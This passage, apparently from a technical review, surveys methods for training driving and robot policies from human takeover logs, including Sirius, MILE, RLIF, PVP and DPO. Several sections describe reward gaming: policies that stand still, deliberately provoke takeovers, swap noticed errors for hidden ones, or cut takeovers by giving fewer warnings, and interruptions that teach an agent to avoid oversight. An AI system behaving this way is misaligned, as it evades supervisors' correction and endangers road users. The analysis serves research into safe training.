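|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% (unchanged) | 1 |
| Takeovers | 2% | 50% | 25 |
| Pre-takeover frames | 3% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot driving | 75% | 30% (the remainder) | 0.4 |

A takeover frame counts 62.5 times as much as an ordinary robot frame. Demonstrations keep their share of the total weight because the robot's own data are poor in the early rounds. The 15 steps before a takeover, which match the operator's reaction time of about two seconds, get zero weight so that the policy does not copy whatever led to the takeover. In the lorry example, this would remove the two seconds of weak braking but would not show the policy what to do instead.

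Car makers can't always use these settings. If ordinary human driving makes up 90 per cent of the training data, takeovers can't also make up 50 per cent. A 50 per cent share may also be too high, since *Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) got its best driving results with takeover data at 20 per cent.

Sirius works in rounds:

1. Train a first policy on a few demonstrations. An earlier version of the paper, *Robot Learning on the Job* (2022), lists between 30 and 80 per task.
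2. Run the policy while a person watches and takes over where necessary, so that every task ends in success.
3. End the round when the new takeover frames amount to a third of the original demonstration frames.
4. Add the recordings to the memory, recompute the weights and train a new policy on everything in it. The robot keeps working with its current policy in the meantime.
5. Repeat from step 2. The experiments had three rounds.

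The memory grows with every round, so Liu and colleagues also tried limiting it to 500 recordings, which was 15 per cent of the total for one task and 30 per cent for another. They compared five rules for what to delete: the oldest recordings, the newest, a random selection, those with the most takeovers or those with the fewest. Deleting the recordings with the fewest takeovers was the only rule that did as well as keeping everything, and training converged about twice as fast. This is mildly encouraging for a fleet that stores only the minute around each takeover.

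Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on two simulated assembly tasks and two real ones, fitting gears and packing coffee pods. They report success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on the real robot than the best earlier methods, which included intervention-weighted regression. The real-robot figure is less certain because it rests on one training run and 32 trials per method for each task. Each task also had a single operator. The share of human-controlled frames fell from round to round, but operators may have stepped in less partly because they had come to trust the robot.

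In simulation, success peaked when takeovers made up half the training, and it fell when Liu and colleagues removed the special weight for any one class. Sirius also beat implicit Q-learning trained on the same data. Liu and colleagues suggest that a critic performs poorly because every recording ends in success. But the comparison may be unfair, because the critic could learn to assign high value to actions that lead to a takeover. Its reward was −0.25 for each pre-takeover step and +0.25 for each takeover step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the reward from any takeover longer than about 18 steps outweighed the penalty before it.

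### Unequal seconds within a takeover

Class weights give every frame of a takeover the same weight. In the lorry log, only 20 of the 100 corrective frames show braking, so if takeovers make up half the loss, the braking frames make up only a tenth. *AutoIntervene* (2026) describes the same problem with robots, where operators keep control for longer than the recovery needs and training on the extra frames dilutes the correction.

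*Graph-Reweighted Behavior Cloning with Human Interventions for Precise Robotic Manipulation* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) weights each short run of actions by the progress it made. The method links similar-looking states from all the recordings into a graph and finds the shortest path from each state to a successful ending. A run of actions gets more weight the more it shortens that path, and zero weight if it makes no progress or moves too far from success along the way. This removes clumsy parts of corrections and keeps useful parts of failed attempts.

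The method reached 91 per cent success on precise assembly tasks after a few offline rounds. The graph also detected 92 of 100 stretches where things temporarily went wrong in recordings that ended in success, while the best of four learned progress models detected 69. Applying the method to cars would be harder because braking for a lorry delays the journey, which makes distance to the destination a poor measure of progress. A safer measure would have to account for the collision that braking avoided.

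### MILE: learning from the absence of a takeover

Intervention-weighted regression and Sirius copy the robot's own actions wherever nobody objected, only with a lower weight. MILE draws a more careful inference. Korkmaz and Bıyık assume, as described earlier, that a person takes over when their preferred action beats the one they *expect* from the robot by more than the effort c. The log contains no Q-values for making this comparison. Korkmaz and Bıyık therefore assume that the person chooses actions with probability proportional to exp Q(s, a). The difference between two Q-values then equals the difference between two log-probabilities, and the chance of a takeover becomes

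P(takeover | s) = E_{a∼π_h}[ Φ( log π_h(a|s) − E_{a′∼π̂}[log π_h(a′|s)] − c ) ]

Here π_h is the person's policy, and π̂ is their *mental model* of the robot, meaning what they expect it to do. MILE trains one network for each. The first is also the robot's new policy, π_θ, and the second has no use after training. The objective is

J = λJ₁ + (1 − λ)J₂, with λ = 0.5

J₁ is the cross-entropy between the predicted and actual takeovers over all time steps. J₂ is the ordinary cloning loss, the average of −log π_θ(a_h|s) over the human-controlled steps.

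To see what J₁ adds, suppose a car can only keep its speed or brake, and the driver is sure that it will keep its speed. The formula gives these chances of a takeover:

| Probability of braking under π_θ | Takeover, c = 1 | Takeover, c = 2.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 50% | 16% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 81% | 25% |

J₁ raises the probability of braking when the driver takes over and lowers it when the driver does nothing, but in that second case it hardly distinguishes 50 per cent from 10. The absence of a takeover therefore rules out only a strong preference for braking. Setting c = 1 is also too low for a road car, because the model would predict takeovers in 16 per cent of steps even for a driver who expects the car to do exactly what they would do. Matching 100 human-controlled steps in 36,000 requires c ≈ 2.8, which makes each step without a takeover even weaker evidence.

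In simulation, MILE came first or tied for first on all four tasks after a single round of 15 episodes. In the 20-round experiment, it matched the simulated expert within ten rounds and then outperformed it, while HG-DAgger, intervention-weighted regression and Sirius mostly fell short. But MILE had a considerable advantage, because the simulated expert decided when to take over using the same formula that MILE fits. The other methods also lacked the initial demonstrations they normally rely on. When Korkmaz and Bıyık provided a few of these on one task, those methods became competitive.

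There is less evidence from real people, but it is more convincing. When one person taught a robot arm to push an octagonal block through a matching hole, MILE reached 80 per cent success after four rounds of three episodes, while the other imitation methods barely improved. In a study with ten participants, the model predicted takeovers better than either a neural classifier or always guessing "no takeover". But these participants intervened 30 to 40 per cent of the time. If a driver took control for only 100 steps in 36,000, always guessing "no takeover" would be right 99.7 per cent of the time and very hard to beat.

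Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge another weakness in the model, which is that it uses only the current state, whereas people may wait to see whether the robot recovers. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that their participants stepped in when progress stalled, and they built a simulated user that does the same. Six learning algorithms ranked in the same order with this simulated user as with real users. The rankings matched less well when simulated users reacted to single bad actions, which is a reason to be wary of results that depend on such users.

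### What training on corrections erases

A network uses the same parameters in every situation, so training it only on corrections also changes how it drives in situations the corrections don't cover. Researchers call the resulting loss of skill *catastrophic forgetting*. The usual remedy is *replay*, which mixes earlier training data with the corrections.

In *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) measured both effects in a driving model. They took scenes reconstructed from real drives, added a pedestrian who steps out from behind a vehicle, and trained the model to copy a rule-based expert. The corrections come from that expert rather than from human takeovers, but the question of how much old data to keep is the same. The table shows results after four rounds.

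| Original data in training | Plans without a collision | Change in error on ordinary driving |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.0% | – |
| 0% | 79.6% | +41.3% |
| 50% | 76.7% | +4.3% |
| 67% | 74.4% | +4.6% |
| 80% | 75.1% | +5.4% |

Replaying half the data reduced the improvement by only 3 points and prevented about nine tenths of the damage. Replaying more did not help further.

Luo and colleagues also trained the model on matching scenes with the parked vehicle but no pedestrian. When they left these scenes out, the share of plans without a collision rose from 75 to 94 per cent, but the model's forward progress in scenes without a pedestrian fell from 0.67 to 0.22. The model had learned to slow down whether or not anyone was there. A car trained on a log in which most corrections are braking could learn the same habit unless the log also contains uneventful drives past parked vehicles.

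Large pretrained models seem to need less replay than small ones. In *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026), two such models learned ten robot tasks one after another. On one set of tasks, when training included 2 per cent of the earlier data, their success on earlier tasks fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, compared with 40 to 50 for small models trained from scratch. The pretrained models lost 70 to 75 points without replay, and almost nothing with a fifth of the earlier data.

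The choice of which old data to replay also matters. *PHASER* (2026) shows that uniform sampling can provide too few examples of a skill that takes up only a brief part of each recording. Corrections from earlier rounds are also a small part of the data, so uniform replay would seldom include them. For driving models, *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) reports severe forgetting when training updates every parameter, and better retention when the training data come from several sources.

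Replay can't repair poor targets, however. *Learning from Mistakes* (2026), which shares its main title with the driving paper by Gao and colleagues, trained a driving policy on targets derived from the policy's own drives. The score rose from 60.7 to 67.3 after two rounds, then fell to 63.6 because of noisy targets and forgetting. Choosing targets from which the car could recover gave a score of 71.3 after one round, while mixing in expert driving contributed little.

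### The ceiling on copying

The main objection to copying, at any weight, is that the cloning loss is lowest when the policy acts exactly as the person did, so more data only makes the copy more faithful. Averaging over many drivers may partly cancel random errors, but not errors that most drivers share, such as braking late. When Korkmaz and Bıyık gave the rival imitation methods expert demonstrations, the methods' success rates rose and then levelled off at about the expert's. The critic of Teegavarapu and colleagues also assigned the robot's final policy values at least as high as those of the human corrections, though part of that gap may reflect different strategies, such as grasping from the other side.

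A simple calculation shows when the objection matters. Suppose a fraction q of the corrective actions are better than the policy's by an average of g, and the rest are worse by an average of h. Copying them helps on balance if

qg > (1 − q)h

The weight multiplies both the benefit and the harm of copying corrections, so it changes the size of the net effect but not whether copying helps. If 90 per cent of corrections are good (q = 0.9), copying helps unless a bad correction does more than nine times as much harm as a good one does good. As the policy improves, q and g shrink, so each correction should probably count for less. The fifty-fifty rule instead raises the weight of each correction from 9 to 49 when corrections fall from 10 to 2 per cent of the data. Capping the weight would be an easy precaution.

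The limit that human skill places on imitation matters little when the person is reliably better than the policy. In the Sirius experiments, the human and robot together completed every task, which left the robot plenty to learn by copying. Copying an attentive driver who sees the car heading for a stationary lorry is similarly useful. Copying helps much less once the policy drives about as well as its supervisors, or when they take over out of impatience. Methods that don't assume good corrections are then more attractive.

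## Can the moment of a takeover serve as the reward?

It is often easier to notice bad driving than to correct it well. A driver who takes over late and brakes too hard gives the policy a poor example to copy, but the takeover itself is still evidence that the car had gone wrong. Luo and colleagues built RLIF (reinforcement learning from intervention feedback) on this idea. The policy pays a penalty whenever a person takes over, and reinforcement learning looks for a way of acting that avoids the penalty:

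1. Start with a few demonstrations, with every reward set to 0.
2. Train a policy on all the data by reinforcement learning.
3. Run the policy while a person watches and takes over for a few steps where they see fit.
4. Give a reward of −1 to the last step before each takeover and 0 to every other step, including those the person controlled.
5. Add all the steps to the data and repeat from step 2.

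Luo and colleagues train the policy with RLPD, an existing actor-critic algorithm that can combine old and new data. The corrections stay in the data, and the critic learns from them what follows from the person's actions, but the objective has no term for imitating them. In the lorry example, the policy would learn to brake at 5 m/s² only if that led to fewer takeovers.

### How far the blame travels

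In the lorry log, the −1 applies to the last tenth of a second before the takeover, although the car should have braked harder two seconds earlier. The critic propagates the penalty backwards, multiplying it by γ at each step, so an action n steps before the penalised one receives −γⁿ.

| Time before the penalised step | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | −0.59 | −0.95 |
| 1 second | −0.35 | −0.90 |
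| 2 seconds | −0.12 | −0.82 |
| 5 seconds | −0.005 | −0.61 |
| 10 seconds | −0.00003 | −0.37 |

With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, little of the penalty for a takeover reaches the mistake that led to it. Luo and colleagues use 0.99, which carries most of the penalty back over several seconds. But this penalizes everything the car did in that time, including keeping to its lane.

However, policy learning depends on the advantage of each action. Seven metres from the lorry at 10 m/s, the driver will take over whatever the car does, so every action has a value close to −1 and none has much advantage. Forty metres away, a plan that brakes properly would avoid the takeover and has a value close to 0, against −0.82 for the weak plan. A good critic therefore attributes the takeover to the early decision, but it can do so only if the data also contain cars that braked earlier in similar scenes. The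 reward is also very sparse, since one takeover an hour gives one non-zero reward in 36,000 steps.

### A model of the supervisor

The penalty is useful only if people take over when the policy is doing badly. Luo and colleagues describe such a person with a simple rule:

P(takeover | s) = β if Q_ref(s, a_exp) > Q_ref(s, a_π) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise

Here a_exp is the action the person would take and a_π is the action the policy takes. Q_ref is the value function the person uses to judge actions, and it may belong to a much better policy than they can carry out. The person tolerates a shortfall in value of up to δ and follows the rule with probability β, which is 0.95 in the simulations.

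That reliability does not match driving well. At ten steps a second, a 5 per cent chance of a needless takeover at each step means one every two seconds on average, while the chance of missing a fault for a full second is only 0.05¹⁰. Drivers are more likely to make the opposite error. They seldom take over at random, but a driver who is looking elsewhere will miss every step of a fault.

With this model, Luo and colleagues bound how much worse the learned policy π̃ can be than the best possible one:

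V* − V_π̃ ≤ min{ V* − V_ref, V* − V_exp } + δε / (1 − γ)

V* is the expected return of the best policy from the starting states, V_exp is that of the person's own policy, and V_ref is that of the policy they judge by. The learned policy disagrees with each of the last two policies in some share of states, and ε is the larger share. The factor 1/(1 − γ) sums the tolerated shortfalls over time. The bound for DAgger has the same form but contains only V* − V_exp.

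Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so no value can exceed 100. Let V* be 100, and consider a supervisor whose driving achieves a value of 60 but who judges like someone who achieves 90. With δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the supervisor's good judgement would make up for their poor driving under RLIF, which loses at most 10 + 10 = 20. The bound for DAgger is 40 + 10 = 50.

The theorem gives RLIF a smaller upper bound on the loss than DAgger, but this does not guarantee a smaller loss, so it does not establish Luo and colleagues' conclusion that RLIF is at least as good as DAgger. The proof also assumes a stricter supervisor than the rule above does, one who takes over whenever the *reference* policy would do better by more than δ. Under the rule above, supervisors compare the policy with their own driving. A policy that exactly copies a bad supervisor's driving would therefore trigger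 only the random takeovers, and the reward would provide no signal for improving it.

The theorem also assumes that this strict supervisor would not take over from themselves. Each of their actions then falls short of the reference by at most δ, so the gap between V_ref and V_exp is at most δ/(1 − γ). With δ = 0.1, that is 10 points out of 100. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a supervisor who is very strict but drives very badly, for whom the method would be most useful.

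### Results with weak supervisors

The simulated tests cover this case anyway. Luo and colleagues simulated a walker, a hopper and a robot hand that turns a pen. Policies of varying quality replaced the human expert. The table shows the strongest and weakest of these experts, on a scale where 100 is roughly optimal.

| Task and expert's own score | RLIF | RLIF, random takeovers | HG-DAgger | Implicit Q-learning |
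|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen, 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 | 43 |
| Pen, 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 | 41 |
| Walker, 110 | 109 | 107 | 54 | 20 |
| Walker, 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 | 47 |
| Hopper, 110 | 109 | 94 | 80 | 26 |
| Hopper, 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 | 25 |

In the two locomotion tasks, RLIF's scores barely depend on the expert's skill. HG-DAgger copies whatever the expert does, so its scores drop sharply when the expert is weak. With the weakest experts, it scores below plain cloning of the initial demonstrations, which scored 54, 44 and 65 on the three tasks.

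The quality of the supervisor's judgement matters much more. On the walker task, Luo and colleagues kept the expert at a score of 20 and made Q_ref worse. RLIF's score fell from 103 to 67 when Q_ref came from data at the 60 per cent level, and to 34 at the 10 per cent level.

But RLIF also started with 10 to 50 recordings from expert-level policies, and its results with random takeovers suggest how much these helped. The timing of random takeovers carries no information about how well the policy is acting. Yet with an expert that scored 40 on the hopper task, RLIF with random takeovers reached 104, well above both the expert and plain cloning. This is probably because the demonstrations contain no takeovers and therefore no penalties, so the critic learns to favour whatever resembles them. A car maker has plenty of ordinary human driving data and could benefit in the same way, though it shouldn't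 credit all of the improvement to the timing of the takeovers.

The last column is the most relevant to training away from the road. RLIF collected fresh data in 100 rounds of five episodes each. A car maker with a new release every three months would need 25 years to complete 100 rounds. In an appendix, Luo and colleagues replaced RLPD with an offline method, implicit Q-learning. Averaged over all expert levels, this version scored 43, 38 and 27 on the three tasks, below plain cloning on each.

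The paper gives few details about this baseline, so it is hard to say whether the algorithm or its settings were at fault. With the strongest experts, the baseline did better when the takeovers were random (69, 80 and 38) than when they carried information (43, 20 and 26). Perhaps random takeovers gave it more good actions to copy. These results don't show that takeover penalties work well with an offline learner.

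Luo and colleagues also tested RLIF with a human operator and a real robot arm, starting from five mediocre demonstrations. The robot learned to fit a peg into a hole with a tolerance of 1.5 millimetres, and succeeded in all 20 test trials after six rounds, or about 20 minutes. It also learned to unfold a cloth, succeeding 95 per cent of the time after seven rounds. Each attempt lasted at most five seconds, so the mistake and the takeover were always close in time. Driving appears in the paper only as a motivating example.

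### Labels instead of rewards

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from Interventions*, turn takeovers into constraints. Their method, Expert Intervention Learning, trains a score Q(s, a) on which high numbers are bad, and the policy picks the action with the lowest score. The log supplies constraints relative to a threshold B:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the policy's actions well before a takeover.
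- Q(s, a) > B for the policy's actions in a fixed window just before a takeover.
- Q(s, a_h) < Q(s, a′) for every alternative a′ wherever the person chose a_h.

Training minimises the total amount by which the score violates them:

L = Σ_good max(0, Q − B) + Σ_bad max(0, B − Q) + λ Σ_corrected Σ_a′ max(0, Q(s, a_h) − Q(s, a′))

Spencer and colleagues set B = 0 and λ = 1. They point out that Q is not a value function in the usual sense, because no equation ties the score at one step to the score at the next. No training target therefore depends on actions nobody tried, which is an advantage for offline use. But someone has to decide how many steps before a takeover to mark as bad. With a window of 15 steps, the last 1.5 seconds of weak braking in the lorry log would be marked as bad and the half-second before that as good enough, although the car was making the same mistake throughout.

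The method has a guarantee similar to DAgger's. Over many rounds, the average loss of the best policy it learns, measured in the situations that policy produces, approaches that of the best single policy in hindsight. This also holds without the third constraint, so in principle an emergency stop button provides enough information. The guarantee assumes the loss is convex in the parameters, which is not true of a neural network.

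In the cornering test, the model car chose among 64 short manoeuvres, each scored by a weighted sum of four features, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, plus a constant. With so little to learn, about a minute of human control was enough. Plain cloning still collided after 1,680 steps of demonstration. But the trained policy kept an average of 0.40 metres from obstacles, compared with the human's 0.68. One would expect this from a method that learns mainly whether anyone objected, since the policy learns to keep only the distance the supervisor will tolerate.

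The expert's habits also affected how fast the policy learned. In simulation, Spencer and colleagues varied how readily the expert took over, and a middle setting worked best. An expert who stepped in at the slightest fault prevented mistakes the policy could have learned from, while a very tolerant one gave it almost no feedback. In a racing game, they used an expert who gave similar-looking states very different scores, and the policy learned quickly at first but then stopped improving.

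### Predicting the takeover

*LaND* (Kahn, Abbeel and Levine, 2020) uses disengagements to train a network to predict them. The network takes a camera image and a sequence of planned heading changes, and estimates the probability that a person will have disengaged the robot at each future step. Training is supervised, and half of each batch comes from sequences that end in a disengagement.

When the robot drives, a planner compares thousands of possible sequences and looks for the one that minimises

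Σ_h ( d̂_{t+h} + α ‖a_{t+h} − g‖² )

where d̂ is the predicted probability of disengagement, a is the planned heading change and g is the direction in which the robot should go. The robot carries out the first action and plans again.

The data came from six hours of driving on 17.4 kilometres of pavement. They contained 34,800 recorded points and 1,926 disengagements, or one every nine metres. Kahn and colleagues trained three methods on these data and tested them on 2.3 kilometres of unfamiliar pavement.

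| Method | Average distance before a disengagement |
|---|---|
| Disengagement predictor with planner | 87.5 m |
| Behaviour cloning | 13.4 m |
| Actor-critic learning, reward −1 per disengagement | 2.0 m |

The bottom row is the most instructive because its learner received essentially RLIF's reward and a fixed dataset, yet performed very poorly. Extrapolation error is a plausible cause, since its algorithm, DDPG, has no protection against it. The predictor used the same signal without a critic trained on targets computed from its own estimates. The comparison isn't entirely fair, though. Kahn and colleagues had to assemble the actor-critic method from existing code, and cloning had to copy data gathered largely by imperfect robot policies, although that data excluded the two metres before each disengagement.

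In a further test, the robot drove 1.3 kilometres of new pavement, trained on the resulting data and drove the same stretch again. The average distance rose from 101 to 218 metres. This single round of an offline loop is encouraging, but it gives little evidence of how the robot would perform in places it had not yet visited.

A large car maker could easily collect 1,926 takeovers, since a fleet with one an hour would need only 1,926 hours. However, if only 0.1 per cent of recorded sequences end in a takeover but half the training sequences do, the network will overestimate the risk. It would predict 91 per cent for a situation where the true takeover probability is 1 per cent. The ranking of the options would stay the same, but a planner that weighs takeovers against progress would brake for very small risks unless someone corrected the probabilities first.

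*Autonomous Driving* (2021), a Radboud University thesis, tests whether a driving model can learn offline from interventions. It combines ordinary imitation with *negative learning*, which trains the model away from the actions that led to an intervention. In the simulator CARLA, offline training on interventions improved the model, but the model could easily overfit when many interventions were alike. Negative learning had only a small effect, though the thesis calls it promising.

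A small effect is not surprising, because marking one of 100 possible paths as wrong leaves 99 others, whereas a correction identifies one that a person chose. The data may also contain no human judgement. *Learning from interventions*, a code repository published by tomcur that seems to belong to the thesis, uses a second neural network as the safety driver. That network has a perfect map of the simulated world and takes over when its output differs from the model's.

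### Avoiding takeovers without driving better

If the reward only penalises takeovers, a policy can score well by driving safely or by standing still. Suppose a car that drives normally causes one takeover an hour. With γ = 0.99, its expected return is about −0.003, the negative of the per-step chance of a takeover divided by 1 − γ. A car that stops on an empty road and never prompts a takeover has a return of 0. The difference is small, but a policy that maximises reward will still stop.

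The robot in the pavement study couldn't exploit this, because its policy controlled only the heading. A car also controls its speed.

Supervisors object to stalling too, as people did in the robot-arm study by Teegavarapu and colleagues. If a driver takes over after the car has stood still for ten seconds, stopping scores −0.37 and normal driving is clearly better. But this depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.9, stopping scores −0.00003 and normal driving scores −0.0003, so stopping still scores higher. Milder overcaution is harder to deter, because a driver may tolerate a car that crawls past every parked van.

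Adding a task reward is more reliable. If the car earns a small reward w for every step of normal progress, driving scores higher than standing still when w exceeds the chance of a takeover per step, here 1/36,000. But a larger w also makes the car accept more takeover risk in exchange for progress. With w = 0.001, a manoeuvre that saves 30 seconds earns about 0.3, ignoring discounting, which justifies up to 30 percentage points of extra takeover risk. Someone therefore has to choose w, although one of the method's main attractions was not having to design a reward.

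Many offline learners also keep the policy close to the recorded driving. If no car in the log stops on a clear road, such a policy is unlikely to start doing so. This seems the best protection that takes little extra work, though it weakens as the log includes more of the policy's own timid driving.

None of these measures deals fully with errors that the supervisor doesn't notice. Suppose braking late for a stationary lorry and following slightly too closely are equally dangerous, but drivers take over in 90 per cent of cases of late braking and only 10 per cent of cases of close following, which is harder to see. If each takeover carries a penalty of 1, the average penalty is 0.9 for late braking and 0.1 for close following. Training therefore removes late braking first and may even replace it with close following. The takeover rate falls either way, so it can't be used to tell whether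 late braking was removed or replaced. A task reward helps only if it measures the hidden danger directly, for example by penalising short following distances.

The penalty is also the same whether the driver takes over to prevent a crash or to reach a different exit.

### Interruptions that distort learning

A policy can learn the wrong behaviour from interruptions even if they carry no penalty. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), give the example of a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains on half of the trips outside, and a person then shuts the robot down and brings it in. If the robot gets no reward for those trips, work outside is worth about 0.5 on average, so it learns to stay indoors, even though the person only wanted to keep it dry.

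Orseau and Armstrong want a learner that neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them. They call it *safely interruptible* if, despite repeated interruptions, it learns the policy that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. To achieve this, they treat an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour instead of an event in its environment. The algorithm's update rule then decides the matter:

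- *Q-learning* computes its target from the best next action. It doesn't matter that a person forced a different one, so Q-learning is safely interruptible.
- *Sarsa* uses the action that the agent actually took next, r + γQ(s′, a′). Forced actions enter its estimates and lower the value of places where interruptions are common, so Sarsa is not safely interruptible.

Sarsa becomes safe if, after an interruption, the target uses an action sampled from the agent's own policy. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) stresses that the result for Q-learning depends on enough exploration. The proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely often, so the interruptions must allow this.

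A takeover log doesn't meet that condition. Just after each handover, the log contains only the driver's actions, so an offline learner has no record of what the policy's own choice would have led to. The proof also assumes that the reward describes the task correctly. Using a reward of −1 per takeover deliberately breaks this assumption, since it makes avoiding interruptions the task.

RLIF is meant to teach the policy to avoid situations in which a person needs to step in. But the reward is just as high if the policy makes the person less likely to step in when needed. A policy that controls only steering and braking has few ways to do this. One that also decides when to warn the driver could easily do it by giving fewer warnings, which would probably lead to fewer takeovers. Car makers that train on this reward should therefore keep the warnings out of the policy's control.

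## What can be learned by comparing the driver's action with the one it replaced?

If a car keeps planning while a person drives, every moment of a takeover yields two actions, the driver's and the policy's. Fifteen metres from the lorry, at 10 m/s, the driver brakes at 5 m/s² while the policy proposes to continue braking at 2.5 m/s². Imitation treats the driver's 5 m/s² as correct, and a takeover penalty depends on neither figure. Comparing the two supports a weaker claim, that 5 was better than 2.5 in this state, which can be true even if the driver braked harder than necessary. The comparison also identifies the policy's mistake, which the driver's action alone does not.

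One way to use such a pair is to train a critic that assigns a higher value to the driver's action than to the policy's. Another is to adjust the policy's probabilities directly.

### Values for both actions

Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, train a driving policy without any reward. In their method, HACO, the critic minimises this difference wherever a person is in control:

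Q(s, a_r) − Q(s, a_h)

Here a_r is the policy's proposal and a_h is the person's action. HACO lowers the estimate for the one action the person overrode, whereas conservative Q-learning uses the same kind of term to lower its estimates for actions outside the log. The critic also learns from every step in the usual way, with the reward set to zero, so values spread from takeovers to the states before them.

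A policy that maximises this critic gains by causing takeovers, because takeovers contain many highly rated actions. When Li and colleagues ran HACO without a countermeasure, the car drove straight at the edge of the road, forcing the person to take over, and it never reached its destination alone. They therefore added a second critic that predicts the penalty from future takeovers. A fixed penalty of 1 per takeover also failed, because the car learned to stay at its starting point, the standing-still problem that a pure takeover penalty can cause.

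HACO instead charges a cost at the first step of each takeover that depends on how far the two actions disagree:

C = 1 − cos(a_r, a_h)

Each action is a pair of numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration, and the cosine measures how closely two pairs point in the same direction. If neither action involves steering, the cost is 2 when the policy accelerates and the driver brakes, and 0 when both brake, however much the force differs. The weak braking in the lorry example would therefore have a cost of 0, so the part of HACO meant to prevent takeovers would not discourage it, although the first critic would still rate it below the driver's braking.

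Peng, Mo and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, give the two actions fixed target values instead. Their method, PVP, uses this loss on the steps that a person drove:

J_PV = E[ (Q(s, a_h) − 1)² + (Q(s, a_r) + 1)² ]

On all steps, whoever was driving, it adds a reward-free version of the usual critic loss:

J_TD = E[ (Q(s, a) − γ max_a′ Q(s′, a′))² ]

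Multiplying out the squares in J_PV gives twice HACO's difference, plus Q(s, a_h)² + Q(s, a_r)² and a constant. The squared terms keep the values bounded. Without them, HACO's difference can decrease without limit, which gives extreme human actions ever more extreme values. When Peng and colleagues put the plain conservative term back into PVP, its success rate in the CARLA driving simulator fell from 73 to 27 per cent.

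If the driver's action gets a reward of +1 and the policy's action gets −1, the critic can learn only from the +1. Learning from a reward requires the next state, and the policy's action never ran, so it has no next state. In a preliminary test with only the +1 reward, the policy kept misbehaving, because this kept the person in control and earned more reward.

PVP still has this problem to some extent. Suppose the critic has learned a value of 1 for hard braking 15 metres from the lorry. With γ = 0.99, J_TD then gives the step before the takeover a value of 0.99, and the weak braking two seconds earlier a value of 0.82. A drive without a takeover contains no labels, so its value tends to 0. In theory, the two losses therefore lead to a higher value for the drive that needed a takeover.

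Two features of the experiments probably prevented this. People drove more than a third of the steps, so the +1 labels also covered plenty of ordinary driving. And if the policy provoked a takeover, that immediately gave its action a −1 label. A car maker could reproduce the first feature by recording the policy's proposed actions alongside the driver's during ordinary driving and labelling those pairs too, but a fixed log offers no substitute for the second.

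### Results from online training

The main test used MetaDrive, a simulator that generates road layouts with traffic and obstacles. A real person supervised the training with a keyboard, and the trained policies then drove alone on unfamiliar maps.

| Method | Steps driven by a person | All training steps | Destination reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 30,000 | 30,000 | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 39,000 | 51,000 | 5% |
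| Intervention-weighted regression | 35,800 | 45,000 | 47% |
| HACO | 19,200 | 40,000 | 14% |
| PVP without J_TD | 13,500 | 40,500 | 22% |
| PVP | 14,600 | 40,000 | 86% |

PVP performed best and used less than half as much human driving as HG-DAgger. Spreading the values to other states was essential, despite the theoretical worry about it. In a version with a gamepad, training took about an hour. In CARLA, PVP reached 73 per cent with 6,600 human steps out of 24,000, compared with 60 per cent for intervention-weighted regression. In the video game Grand Theft Auto V, it learned to drive in 16 minutes with 1,200 human steps.

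The rankings are less certain than they look in the table. HACO reached 14 per cent here, but it reached 83 per cent on the same benchmark in experiments by Li and colleagues, after 50 minutes and 8,316 human steps out of 30,000. That test used a steering wheel and different people, which may explain part of the gap. Most of the rival methods had very few supervised runs, because these take a lot of human time. The PVP figures also come from the best checkpoint of each run, which raises every method's score somewhat.

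*Data-Efficient Learning from Human Interventions for Mobile Robots* (Peng, Liu and Zhou, 2025) extends the method to physical robots. Its algorithm, PVP4Real, adds a cloning term, −log π(a_h|s), and trains a four-legged robot and a wheeled delivery robot from scratch. Each task took 2,000 steps, or about seven minutes of supervision, and training finished within 15 minutes. In a corridor, a robot using only camera and depth images got past static obstacles in 85 per cent of trials and past a moving person in 90 per cent, compared with 50 and 45 per cent for behaviour cloning. When the four-legged robot had to follow a person round a sharp turn that was not in its training, PVP4Real succeeded in all 20 trials and behaviour cloning in none.

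Cloning was trained on about 2,000 steps of human demonstrations, but demonstrations rarely show a robot that is stuck or has lost sight of the person. The robot experiments therefore can't separate the benefit of the value labels from the benefit of collecting data where the policy fails. Running HG-DAgger on the same robots would have helped separate them.

All three methods trained online, with the policy changing while the person watched, but some parts carry over easily to a fixed log. The +1 and −1 labels need only the two recorded actions, and the cloning term needs only the driver's action. Drawing half of each training batch from human-driven steps, as PVP does, works just as well offline. The maximum in J_TD is harder to transfer because it can select an action that nobody tried, and the −1 label lowers the value estimate for only one such action in each state.

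No experiment in these three papers applies the value labels to a fixed log. Li and colleagues trained conservative Q-learning offline on 36,000 steps of human demonstrations, and it reached only 11 per cent. But those data contained no takeovers, so we can learn little from the result about comparing the driver's action with the one it replaced.

### Raising one probability relative to another

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) does without a critic altogether. It comes from the training of language models, where people choose the better of two answers. For a takeover, the preferred "answer" is the driver's action:

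L = −E[ log σ( β log(π(a_h|s) / π_ref(a_h|s)) − β log(π(a_r|s) / π_ref(a_r|s)) ) ]

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. The *reference policy* π_ref is a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and β scales the difference between the two log-ratios. The loss falls when training raises the probability of the driver's action relative to that of the policy's action.

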